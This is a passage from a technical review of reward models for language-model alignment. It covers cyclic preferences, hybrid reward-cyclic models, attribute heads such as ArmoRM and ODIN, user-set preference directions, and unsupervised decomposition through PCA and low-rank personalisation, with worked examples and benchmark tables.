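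Better results on common benchmarks are not evidence of cycles either. RewardBench has only one pair of responses for each prompt, so a model that gives each response a single score could get every prompt right. Cycles in the test therefore cannot explain why Zhang and colleagues' best models beat Bradley–Terry there by 7.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 1.3 points at 8 billion.

Measuring how far real judgements depart from a single score requires repeated judgements of the same responses. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a statistical test for such departures. It covers Bradley–Terry and similar models that replace σ with another function. When every pair among n items has k judgements, the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Detecting a departure half as large therefore takes four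 times as many judgements per pair. A positive result would rule out only the chosen single-score model and would not prove that the data contains a cycle.

### One subspace is not the Bradley–Terry model

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a General Preference Model with one subspace can represent the cycle described above, because with unit-length embeddings its score is sin(θ_A − θ_B). It behaves like a ranking only if all the responses to a prompt lie within a half-circle. Umer and colleagues nevertheless treat their one-subspace version as an ordinary reward model, describing it as giving a "BT-style scalar reward".

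Umer and colleagues average each response's scores into one number, but unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, which depends on the response alone, that number also depends on which other responses are in the group. Their separately trained Bradley–Terry model therefore provides the comparison between an ordinary reward and several scores, rather than their comparison of one subspace with three.

### Why one subspace cannot hold a cycle and an overall winner

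One subspace can represent a cycle or a ranking, but not a cycle of responses A₁ to Aₙ together with a response D that beats every response in the cycle.

1. D beats Aᵢ only if sin(θ_D − θᵢ) is positive. Let φᵢ be the angle by which D is ahead of Aᵢ. Every φᵢ must then lie strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, so all the members lie in the half-circle behind D.
2. The comparison between two members depends on sin(θᵢ − θⱼ), which equals sin(φⱼ − φᵢ). Both angles are between 0 and 180 degrees, so their difference is between −180 and 180 degrees. In that range, the sine is positive exactly when the difference is positive.
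3. Aᵢ therefore beats Aⱼ exactly when φᵢ is smaller than φⱼ. This ranks the members by a single number, and a ranking contains no cycle.

Distances from the origin do not affect the argument, because they change the size of a score but not its sign. The same reasoning shows that, with only one subspace, no response can lose to every member of a cycle. If three good answers formed a cycle, the model could not rank gibberish below all three.

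A second subspace solves the problem. Huang and colleagues give a construction that works for a cycle of any length. Scaled to unit length and written with the sign convention used here, it looks like this for a cycle of three:

| Response | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | distance 0.71, at 240° | distance 0.71, at 0° |
| B | distance 0.71, at 120° | distance 0.71, at 0° |
| C | distance 0.71, at 0° | distance 0.71, at 0° |
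| D | at the origin | distance 1, at 90° |

In subspace 1, A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats one of the others by 0.43, and D ties with all three. In subspace 2, A, B and C tie with each other, and D beats each of them by 0.71.

### Adding a separate ranking

Huang and colleagues argue for adding an ordinary reward to the subspace scores because of a theorem that, for any fixed number of subspaces, there is some cycle of responses whose members cannot all be beaten by another response. To prove it, they place the members at the same evenly spaced angles in every subspace. Any other response's advantage over the members then varies as a sine wave around the circle, so with enough members it must lose to some of them.

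This proof covers only that one placement of the cycle. The model could place the same cycle differently, and the paper's construction with two subspaces allows a winner for a cycle of any length. The proof does show that training could produce embeddings that allow no winner, even if better ones exist.

Huang and colleagues also justify their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model with a result from game theory that any table of pairwise scores splits into a ranking and a purely cyclic remainder. For example, suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 0.5. Averaging each response's scores against all three, including zero against itself, gives the ranking, with A at 0.5, B at 0 and C at −0.5. Subtracting the differences between these averages from the original scores leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 1.5.

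Huang and colleagues clip the reward, so it can raise a response above every member of any cycle only if the clipping range is wide enough to outweigh the largest possible cyclic score.

They tested this on synthetic data from UltraFeedback in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all three. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognise the winner, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned to recognise the winner sooner than a General Preference Model with two subspaces and reached a higher final accuracy. A General Preference Model with one subspace never learned the cycle, as expected from the half-circle argument.

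### Results on ordinary preference data

Huang and colleagues then trained all three kinds of model on the Skywork-Reward data and tested them on RewardBench 2. These are the average scores:

| Model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model, one subspace | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model, two subspaces | 56.40 | 69.69 |
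| Hybrid, reward plus one subspace | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, reward plus two subspaces | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The best hybrid model beats the best alternative by 1.23 points with the smaller base model and by 0.85 with the larger. Some design changes matter about as much. With the larger base model and two subspaces, removing the unit-length rule raised the hybrid's score from 70.67 to 71.25, higher than any version in the table. There are also losses that the average doesn't show. Compared with Bradley–Terry, the best hybrid with the larger base model gained 3.8 points on factuality but lost 4.4 on mathematics.

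Huang and colleagues emphasise the ties domain, where several answers are equally correct. At the larger size, the hybrid model scored 74.51% in this domain, against 73.53% for the best alternatives. All the scores in the domain are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that it has 102 questions and the hybrid model got one more right. Its lead at the smaller size is also one question. Like the original RewardBench, this test contains no cycles, so the results cannot show that the cyclic part represents cyclic judgements.

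The cyclic part of the score may not be purely cyclic. The subspace scores contain no ranking only if the embeddings average to zero. In the smaller hybrid model with one subspace, Huang and colleagues measured an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53, and they acknowledge that the cyclic part may carry some transitive signal. Before weighting, a response's mean score against all the others can therefore reach 0.53 in either direction, where the largest possible score in a single comparison is 1. This means the subspace can favour some responses over the rest quite strongly, as a reward does.

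Their experiments on training a policy suggest the same thing. They used Self-Play Preference Optimization, in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt and learns to favour those that beat the others most often. Over three rounds, they multiplied the reward part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t, where t is the round and λ is a constant (unrelated to the subspace weights). With λ = 1, the cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round and only 0.42 in the third. With the smaller preference models, this schedule gave a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 42.1% for the General Preference Model and 40.9% for Bradley–Terry, both without a schedule.

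They tried other values of λ with the larger preference model and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| λ | Weight of the reward part, rounds 1 to 3 | Weight of the cyclic part, rounds 1 to 3 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15% |
| 1 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 0.00, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90% |
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 40.62% |
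| −2 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.27% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that training should begin with the ranking and add the cyclic part gradually. But the win rates differed little given how much the weights changed. With λ = 2, the cyclic part counted against a response in every round, and the win rate fell by only half a percentage point compared with constant weights. With λ = −2, the reward part counted against a response in every round, and the win rate was still 37.27%. That would be surprising if the reward part alone measured general quality, so the subspaces probably learned much of the same ranking.

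## How is a reward split when attribute labels exist?

If judges rate each response on named attributes such as accuracy and safety, a developer can train a separate head on the ratings for each attribute. Each head then corresponds to a named attribute, unlike the subspaces of the General Preference Model.

Labels for each attribute also prevent a mistake that overall choices can cause. Suppose a reward model adds up several attribute scores and learns only which response the judge picked. When the judge picks a fluent answer over a more accurate one, the Bradley–Terry loss raises all of the fluent answer's scores, including its accuracy score. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict in image generators, where a picture can win overall but match the prompt less well. In its method, the generator receives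 labels during training for whether each picture wins, loses or ties on each attribute. A generator trained this way only on pairs with such conflicts did better than one trained in the standard way on randomly chosen pairs. Reward models for text more often learn from numerical ratings.

### One linear head per attribute

Each head i computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h, and training reduces the squared error between that sum and the judge's rating:

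r_i = w_iᵀ h

loss = (r₁ − rating₁)² + (r₂ − rating₂)² + …

Ratings contain information that comparisons discard. On a five-point scale, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3 both become the same comparison result, "the second response won". The output of a head trained on ratings can also be interpreted by itself, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. For example, an output of 3.8 for helpfulness is an estimate of the response's helpfulness rating.

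Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, the model that most later work on attribute heads starts from or competes with. They froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that had already been trained with a Bradley–Terry objective, then fitted 19 heads to ratings from eight datasets. Because only the last layer changed, they could save the hidden states and fit the heads on a CPU with standard regression software. The heads therefore predict honesty, verbosity and other attributes from a representation trained only on overall preference.

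A gate combines the 19 scores. Like the gate in the General Preference Model, it uses only the prompt, and its weights g_i are non-negative and add up to 1. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the heads fixed and trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs from ten datasets. The safety head should get a large weight on a prompt that could easily draw out a dangerous answer and a small weight on a mathematics problem.

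Since every head is linear in h, so is the total:

R = g₁ r₁ + g₂ r₂ + … = (g₁ w₁ + g₂ w₂ + …)ᵀ h

For any one prompt, ArmoRM is thus equivalent to an ordinary reward model with one output, and the gate determines which model that is. ArmoRM can rank responses by different standards for different prompts, but it cannot represent a cycle of preferences among responses to the same prompt, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

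Most of the 19 scores turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. The gate cannot give verbosity a negative weight, so every mixture would have favoured long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

r_i′ = r_i − c_i · r_verbosity

The coefficient c_i sets how much of the verbosity score is subtracted from attribute i's score. It is chosen so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback responses. The effect is easier to calculate with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If helpfulness and verbosity scores have the same spread and a Pearson correlation of 0.7, removing that correlation requires a c_i of 0.7, and the subtraction removes 49% of the variance in helpfulness. Some of that variance may be real quality, since longer answers are sometimes more helpful. The correlation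 could also return on prompts unlike those in UltraFeedback.

ArmoRM beat the Bradley–Terry model it was built on in three of RewardBench's four main categories:

| Model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |

This comparison does not separate the effect of the heads from that of the gate and the additional training data.

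*reward-lens* (2026) measured how the score difference between two responses builds up through the 32 layers of ArmoRM and of a single-output Skywork reward model. In the Skywork model, the difference reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers, whichever quality the pairs tested. In ArmoRM, this halfway point came earlier on average, earliest for correctness, and varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's multiple heads and gate. But the two models also differ in their base model and training data, and training on the attribute ratings did not change ArmoRM's layers, so comparing one model of each kind is not enough to establish the cause.

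### Predicting a range of ratings

A head trained on squared error learns the average rating. If half the judges give a joke 1 and the other half give it 5, the head predicts 3, a rating that nobody gave. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, replaces each head with several, one for each quantile of the ratings. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. For a quantile τ and a prediction q, the loss is

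τ · (rating − q) if the rating is above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − rating) if it is below

With τ = 0.9, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so q rises until only a tenth of the ratings exceed it. For the joke, the 0.25 quantile would be 1 and the 0.75 quantile would be 5.

As in ArmoRM, the model's body stays frozen, and a gate weights each attribute's quantiles and adds them up across attributes. The result is a weighted average of the quantiles, although Dorka calls it a mixture of the attributes' distributions. If a response is certain to get 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, equal weights give a certain 3, whereas a true mixture would put half its probability on 1 and half on 5. The combined distribution can still show disagreement about a single attribute, but it doesn't show conflict between attributes, which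 is true of any weighted sum.

Dorka's model averaged 91.2 on RewardBench, barely more than ArmoRM's 90.8. The range of ratings helps more when training a policy to avoid bad answers. Dorka replaces the average reward with the average of −e^(−cr), where r is the reward and c is a positive constant. With c = 1, a response that everyone rates 3 scores −0.05, and one that half the judges rate 1 and the other half rate 5 scores −0.19, although both have a mean of 3. A policy trained this way produced fewer extremely negative responses than one trained on the mean.

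### A head for length

ArmoRM's verbosity correction comes after training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built the separation into training, with one head for quality and one for length. Length is a convenient attribute because a program can count tokens and no annotator is needed. The sum of the two heads learns the overall choices through the Bradley–Terry loss, and two further terms push the heads apart:

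length term = |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

orthogonality term = |w_quality · w_length|

The length term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with the number of tokens and the length score has a perfect one. The orthogonality term reaches zero when the weight vectors of the two heads are at right angles. Setting the quality weights to zero would satisfy both terms, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this. They then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head.

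In their test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The separation is less complete than the correlation suggests. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when the preferred response was longer, and rose only from 39.3% to 45.4% when it was shorter. The preferred response was longer in 66% of the test pairs, which implies that the quality head chose the longer response about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. The correlation probably misses this preference because it covers responses to many different prompts, so it can be zero overall even if the model still tends to give a higher reward to the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

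Chen and colleagues restrict the method to cases where every head but one has its own supervision, because the data alone does not determine how to separate unlabeled factors. Splitting a reward without labels therefore requires other assumptions.

### Training both kinds of head together

ArmoRM's ratings cannot improve the representation that its heads depend on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a different group from the developers of the General Preference Model, train the whole network with a Bradley–Terry head and attribute heads at the same time:

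loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + (r₁ − rating₁)² + (r₂ − rating₂)² + …

The first term averages over preference pairs, and the rest averages over rated responses. The two datasets need not share any prompts, so a developer can combine abundant comparisons with scarce ratings. After training, the developer can use the Bradley–Terry head, the average of the attribute heads, or both.

The group gives two arguments for why each head should help the other. One concerns the best linear heads on a shared representation. The average of the attribute heads then equals a multiple of the Bradley–Terry score plus a bounded remainder, which gives

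average attribute score ≥ c · r − ε

If the ratings, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference, c is not negative, and a higher Bradley–Terry score guarantees a higher minimum for the average attribute score. This guarantee is weak because the constant ε can be so large that the minimum never matters. It also covers only the average, so accuracy could fall while coherence rises. It would hold even for heads fitted separately to a frozen representation, so it does not show that joint training improves anything.

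The other argument does address joint training. Each rating adds information about the parameters that the heads share, so the estimates of those parameters vary less from one training sample to another, and both heads make smaller errors. The proof assumes that one setting of the shared parameters is right for both tasks. Biased ratings could break this assumption by pulling the representation away from what predicts preferences well. The balance between the terms also matters somewhat. The Bradley–Terry head did slightly worse than one trained alone when the ratings had ten times their usual weight, and the attribute heads did slightly worse than ones trained alone when the ratings had a hundredth of their usual weight.

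To test the method on unfamiliar data, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it on pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset, with human ratings from a dataset called HelpSteer2, and measured accuracy on two other collections of preferences. The alternatives in the table are an average or minimum over three Bradley–Terry models and GRM, a reward model that also trains on generating text:

| Training pairs | Test data | Bradley–Terry | Three models | GRM | Joint training |
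|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | 72.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | 68.8 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 72.9 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 73.0 |

The Bradley–Terry head gains 7 to 10 points on HHH-Alignment and 2 to 4 on MT-Bench, though the three-model ensemble scores slightly higher than it on MT-Bench at the larger size. Some of the gain may come from HelpSteer2's human-rated responses themselves, which the plain Bradley–Terry model never trained on. A smaller experiment removes this difference by taking both the ratings and the preference pairs from UltraFeedback. In that experiment, joint training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from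 52.9 to 56.4, which suggests that the ratings help, although both scores are close to what guessing would score.

Joint training also helps when the scores are used to train a policy. In a test with prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data, a separate "gold" reward model rated the policies. Ratings fell for the policy trained with ODIN's quality head and kept rising for the one trained with the joint model's Bradley–Terry head.

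The attribute heads gained even more. With Mistral-7B and 40,000 pairs, their average score on RewardBench rose from 66.0 to 79.9. An 8-billion-parameter version with an ArmoRM-style gate matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 in the group's own comparison, using 20,000 rated responses compared with ArmoRM's 585,400. But that version learned its preferences from Skywork-Reward data, and ArmoRM had ranked most of the pairs in the original Skywork-Reward dataset, so ArmoRM's ratings probably contributed to the result.

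RewardBench checks only whether the combined score favours the preferred response, so the heads could improve on it by all moving towards overall preference, without getting better at measuring their own attributes. Results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, give some reason to doubt that each head measures its own attribute. The preferred answer is the detailed one in its easy questions and the short one in its hard questions. After joint training, the verbosity head rated the detailed answers about 0.3 normalised units lower than the short ones in both groups. A developer who relied on the head's name would misread its scores, unless Zhang, Liu and colleagues reversed the sign for this attribute.

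### Choosing the weights

Developers can combine the heads by averaging them, which is the simplest method, by tuning one fixed set of weights, or by training a gate. All three methods give the same weights to two people who ask the same question, even if one wants a full explanation and the other wants a single sentence.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, let the user set the weights. In their method, Directional Preference Alignment, a preference is a vector v of length 1, with one coordinate for each attribute, and the reward is its dot product with the attribute scores. For helpfulness and verbosity,

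R = v₁ · helpfulness + v₂ · verbosity, with v₁² + v₂² = 1

The vector v = (0.8, −0.6) asks for helpful answers and penalises long ones. Take two answers with invented scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

| | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward for v = (1, 0) | Reward for v = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 80 | 70 | 80 | 0.8 × 80 − 0.6 × 70 = 22 |
| Short answer | 70 | 40 | 70 | 0.8 × 70 − 0.6 × 40 = 32 |

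A user who cares only about helpfulness, (1, 0), gets the long answer, and one who chooses (0.8, −0.6) gets the short one. With two attributes, a single angle describes the preference. The first user's vector is at 0 degrees and the second's is at about −37 degrees. The winner changes at about −18 degrees, where the long answer's 10 extra points of helpfulness offset its 30 extra points of verbosity. Fixing the vector's length at 1 doesn't change which answer wins, because doubling both weights would double both rewards. But the scale of the scores can change the winner. If verbosity scores were twice as spread out, the same vector would penalise verbosity twice as heavily.

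To make a policy follow these vectors, Wang, Lin and colleagues wrote the weights into the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before the user's message. For each training prompt, they drew five directions, generated 16 responses for each direction, and kept the one with the highest reward. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the selected responses and repeated the process for four rounds. They drew directions only from 0 to −45 degrees because they reasoned that helpfulness already rises with verbosity, so length doesn't need an explicit reward.

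When scored by its own reward model, the policy achieved better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than a comparable model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, it was only competitive with the DPO model. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate responses differently. A user of this method controls helpfulness as the reward model measures it, including any bias in that measure.

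### Unusual weightings

Some users want longer responses, for instance when they ask for a long list of synonyms. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the Directional Preference Alignment model on directions from +10 to +45 degrees, which are outside its training range. They compared their method with a baseline that generates five responses for the direction the user requested. Their method generates one response for each of five directions within 30 degrees of the requested one. Both keep the response with the highest reward for the requested direction.

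These are the percentages of comparisons that the neighbouring directions won:

| Requested direction | GPT-4o-mini as judge, UltraFeedback | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, UltraFeedback | Human judges, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10° | 55.1 | 53.4 | not tested |
| +20° | 53.4 | 53.6 | 50.6 |
| +45° | 69.1 | 57.6 | 72.1 |

The advantage is largest far from the training range, though it is much smaller when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than by GPT-4o-mini. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model gets worse on unfamiliar weightings and that nearby directions are better trained. They assume this decline in their theory and infer it from the win rates, but they don't measure how the quality of individual responses changes with the angle.

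Two details make their explanation less certain. When the request is +45 degrees, all five directions lie within 30 degrees of it, so they are at least +15 and also fall outside the training range. And an ordinary instruction-tuned Mistral model, never trained on preference directions, had the largest gain in the study, with a win rate of 94.3% at +45 degrees on HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, the same model won only 52.4% at that angle. The five different instructions may just produce a more varied set of responses to choose from. Whatever the cause, a developer can't safely assume that a policy will follow any weights a user enters.

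### The cost and overlap of labels

Rating several attributes takes more work than choosing between two answers. HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 human-rated responses, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that its several layers of human oversight and quality control would be hard to extend to a much larger dataset. UltraFeedback has about twelve times as many responses, but GPT-4 rated them. Any bias in its ratings can pass into the attribute heads and then into the policy.

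The evidence on whether human ratings are worth their price is mixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that attribute heads on Gemma-2B-it scored 55.8 on RewardBench with the human-rated HelpSteer2 and 50.6 with UltraFeedback, which is larger and rated by AI. On Mistral-7B, the result was reversed, with 66.0 for HelpSteer2 and 76.3 for UltraFeedback.

More labels would not necessarily keep the heads apart, because ratings of different attributes tend to rise and fall together. With linear heads on a fixed representation, the difference between two heads is itself a regression on the difference between their ratings:

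w_honesty − w_truthfulness = the best linear predictor of (honesty rating − truthfulness rating)

If the honesty and truthfulness ratings were the same for every response, the two heads would be identical. If the ratings differed for only 5% of responses, the model would have to learn the distinction from those few cases, and careless ratings could easily obscure it. The gate makes such overlap hard to notice, because when two heads give nearly the same scores, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the total. A large weight on honesty therefore does not show that honesty, rather than truthfulness, decided the result.

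## How can a reward be split without attribute labels?

Choices alone do not determine how to split a reward, so a method without attribute labels needs some other rule. Researchers have used variance in the model's hidden states, differences between people, and sparsity (only a few features are active for any one response). The General Preference Model uses none of these.

### Principal components of preference differences

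An ordinary reward model scores a response along one direction of its hidden state, r = w · h, and any other direction would give another reward. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for useful directions in four steps and call the result a Decomposed Reward Model:

1. Run a frozen model on both responses in each preference pair and record the hidden states.
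2. Subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's, z = h(chosen) − h(rejected).
3. Run a principal component analysis (PCA) on these differences. The first component is the direction in which they vary most. Each later component has the most remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones.
4. Use each component wᵢ as the last layer of a separate reward, rᵢ = wᵢ · h.

Luo and colleagues used about 550,000 pairs, some judged by humans and some by GPT-4. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers gives 2,048 components, and they kept the first 50 for most experiments.

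Suppose that the hidden state has only two numbers, and four pairs give the differences in this table:

| Pair | Difference z | Along (0.71, 0.71) | Along (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| 4 | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 0 |

The average difference is (0.5, −0.5). After we subtract it, each coordinate has a variance of 4.25, and their covariance is 3.75. The components are therefore (0.71, 0.71), with a variance of 4.25 + 3.75 = 8, and (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 4.25 − 3.75 = 0.5.

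Suppose the first component tracks length and the second tracks accuracy. The judge chose the longer response twice and the shorter one twice, so length does not predict its choices. It chose the more accurate response in both pairs where accuracy differed. PCA still ranks length first, with 94% of the variance, because the responses differ more in length than in accuracy.

### How a new user's examples set the signs and weights

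PCA finds a line, not which way along it is better. The component (−0.71, −0.71) is as valid as (0.71, 0.71), but one rewards short responses and the other long ones. Luo and colleagues keep both versions of each component, so 50 components give 100 reward heads. A few choices by a new user then determine how much each head counts:

kᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ) / (e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂) + …)

Here Lᵢ is the average Bradley–Terry loss of head i on the user's choices, computed after rescaling the features so that large values do not dominate. A head that predicts the user's choices well has a low loss and gets a large weight.

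Imagine a user who makes one choice, with a difference of (1, −2). The chosen response is shorter and more accurate. For a single example, e^(−L) is simply σ of the head's margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's). Leaving out the rescaling, the weights are:

| Head | Margin | σ(margin) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer is better | −0.71 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Shorter is better | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
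| More accurate is better | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Less accurate is better | −2.12 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Opposite heads partly cancel, leaving weights of −0.17 on length and 0.39 on accuracy. The user's reward direction is then (0.16, −0.40), close to the example's direction, (1, −2).

This closeness arises because, when the margins are small, the net weight on each component is proportional to the user's average margin along it. The method is then roughly equivalent to averaging the differences in the user's choices and keeping only the part that lies within the 50 components. With five examples and 2,048 dimensions, that average is very noisy, and discarding most of the dimensions removes much of the noise.

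### Does variance reflect preference?

Luo and colleagues motivate PCA by comparing it with Bradley–Terry training, which maximises the average of log σ(w · z). For small margins,

log σ(w · z) ≈ −log 2 + (w · z)/2 − (w · z)²/8

The middle term favours directions in which the chosen responses score higher on average. Luo and colleagues assume that the differences average to zero, which removes this term. Only the last term remains, and it favours the direction with the least variance. They leave its coefficient as an unspecified constant and describe the connection with PCA as approximate. However, they expect the component with the most variance to be the most informative, which the derivation does not support.

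PCA also makes little use of the judge's choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, which has the same square. The choices can therefore affect the components only through the average difference, which the standard software subtracts. In the example above, this subtraction halves the variance along accuracy, from 1 to 0.5, because the judge consistently favoured accurate responses.

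Information about preferences can still enter through the hidden states. Two of the three models that Luo and colleagues decomposed were already reward models, so their hidden states probably vary a lot along the direction used for scoring.

### What single components predict

Luo and colleagues tested each of the 100 heads on five categories of the Reasonable Preference Reversal test, whose pairs come with a stated criterion. For comparison, they trained a single head on the same pairs and the same frozen model. These are the accuracies in percent:

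| Category | Single head, Gemma 2B | Best component, Gemma 2B | Single head, Llama 3 8B | Best component, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 | 71.9 | 89.9 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 91.2 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 98.1 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Humour and entertainment | 69.0 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 95.2 |

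The best component is whichever of the 100 heads scores highest on the test data, so its score is inflated. Luck alone cannot explain the results, because the best of 100 heads guessing at random would typically score about 64% on a category with about 85 examples. Some directions in the hidden state predict humour or user-friendliness much better than the trained head does, but a developer without the test answers would not know which ones to use.

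The first component was the best single head on RewardBench overall. With the Gemma model, it scored 73.5% and the trained head scored 73.3%. With the Llama model, it scored 86.9% and the trained head scored 86.2%. These gaps are too small to matter, since the trained Llama head scored 87.1% in another experiment in the paper.

### What adaptation adds

A developer can find suitable directions from a few examples instead. Luo and colleagues treated each test category as a user, drew 5 examples from it (15 for RewardBench) and set the weights as described above. They repeated this with 20 different draws. As a control, they used 100 random directions with the same adaptation:

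| Test | Frozen model | Trained single head | Random directions, adapted | Principal components, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Reversal | Gemma 2B reward model | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Preference Reversal | Llama 3 8B reward model | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Preference Reversal | Gemma 2 9B chat model | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B reward model | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| RewardBench | Llama 3 8B reward model | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
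| RewardBench | Gemma 2 9B chat model | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

For the two reward models, the random column gives the better of two ways of drawing the directions. In the first row, the principal components score 18.6 points higher than the single head, and random directions score 13.4 points higher. Much of the improvement in that row comes from having examples of the category, which the single head never got. The principal components do better than random directions in every row, and by the widest margins on the chat model, which had no reward training.

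Even that advantage may not come entirely from PCA. The principal components came in opposite pairs, so a head irrelevant to a user cancelled with its opposite. Unless the random directions also came in pairs, the irrelevant ones added noise to the reward.

Luo and colleagues also tested an ensemble of 100 trained heads. With the Gemma reward model, it scored 72.1% on the Preference Reversal test after adaptation, barely more than the single head. Heads trained on the same choices were apparently too similar for reweighting to make much difference.

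### Directions from differences between people

PCA does not use information about who made each choice. Another family of methods uses it to find directions that explain why people choose differently. These methods assume that a few shared rewards can describe most people's tastes. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou found some evidence for this assumption. In their study, 21 preference categories, selected from nearly 5,000, capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals.

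Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapt a technique from recommender systems. Imagine a table with a row for each person, a column for each response, and that person's reward in each cell. If the table has a low rank, B, every row is a mixture of the same B rows. For person u, the reward is

r_u = w_u,1 · R₁ + w_u,2 · R₂ + … + w_u,B · R_B

where R₁ to R_B are the shared rewards and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Each shared reward is a linear function of a frozen reward model's hidden state, as in PCA. LoRe learns the shared rewards and everyone's weights together, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on each person's own choices. For a new person, it keeps the shared rewards fixed and fits only the B weights.

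The learned directions then depend on how people's tastes differ. Suppose Ann's reward is accuracy + length and Ben's is accuracy − length. Both care equally about accuracy, so their choices give no way to separate it from their other tastes. LoRe could fit them perfectly with two shared rewards, "accurate and long" and "accurate and short", which describe kinds of people rather than attributes. If everyone had the same tastes, the model could learn only one direction from their choices, however many it allowed.

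Even with disagreement, the shared rewards are not unique. Ann and Ben also fit the pair accuracy + 2 × length and accuracy − 2 × length, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for Ann and the reverse for Ben. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, state the general problem for a version without restrictions on the weights:

Λᵀ Φ = (Λᵀ M⁻¹)(M Φ)

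Here Λ contains the people's weights, Φ contains the shared rewards, and M is any invertible matrix. Mixing the shared rewards with M and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. The choices can therefore at best determine the space that the shared rewards span, not the axes within it. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, which stabilises training by controlling the scale, but rotating the axes leaves this penalty unchanged.

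### Do the shared directions predict new people's choices?

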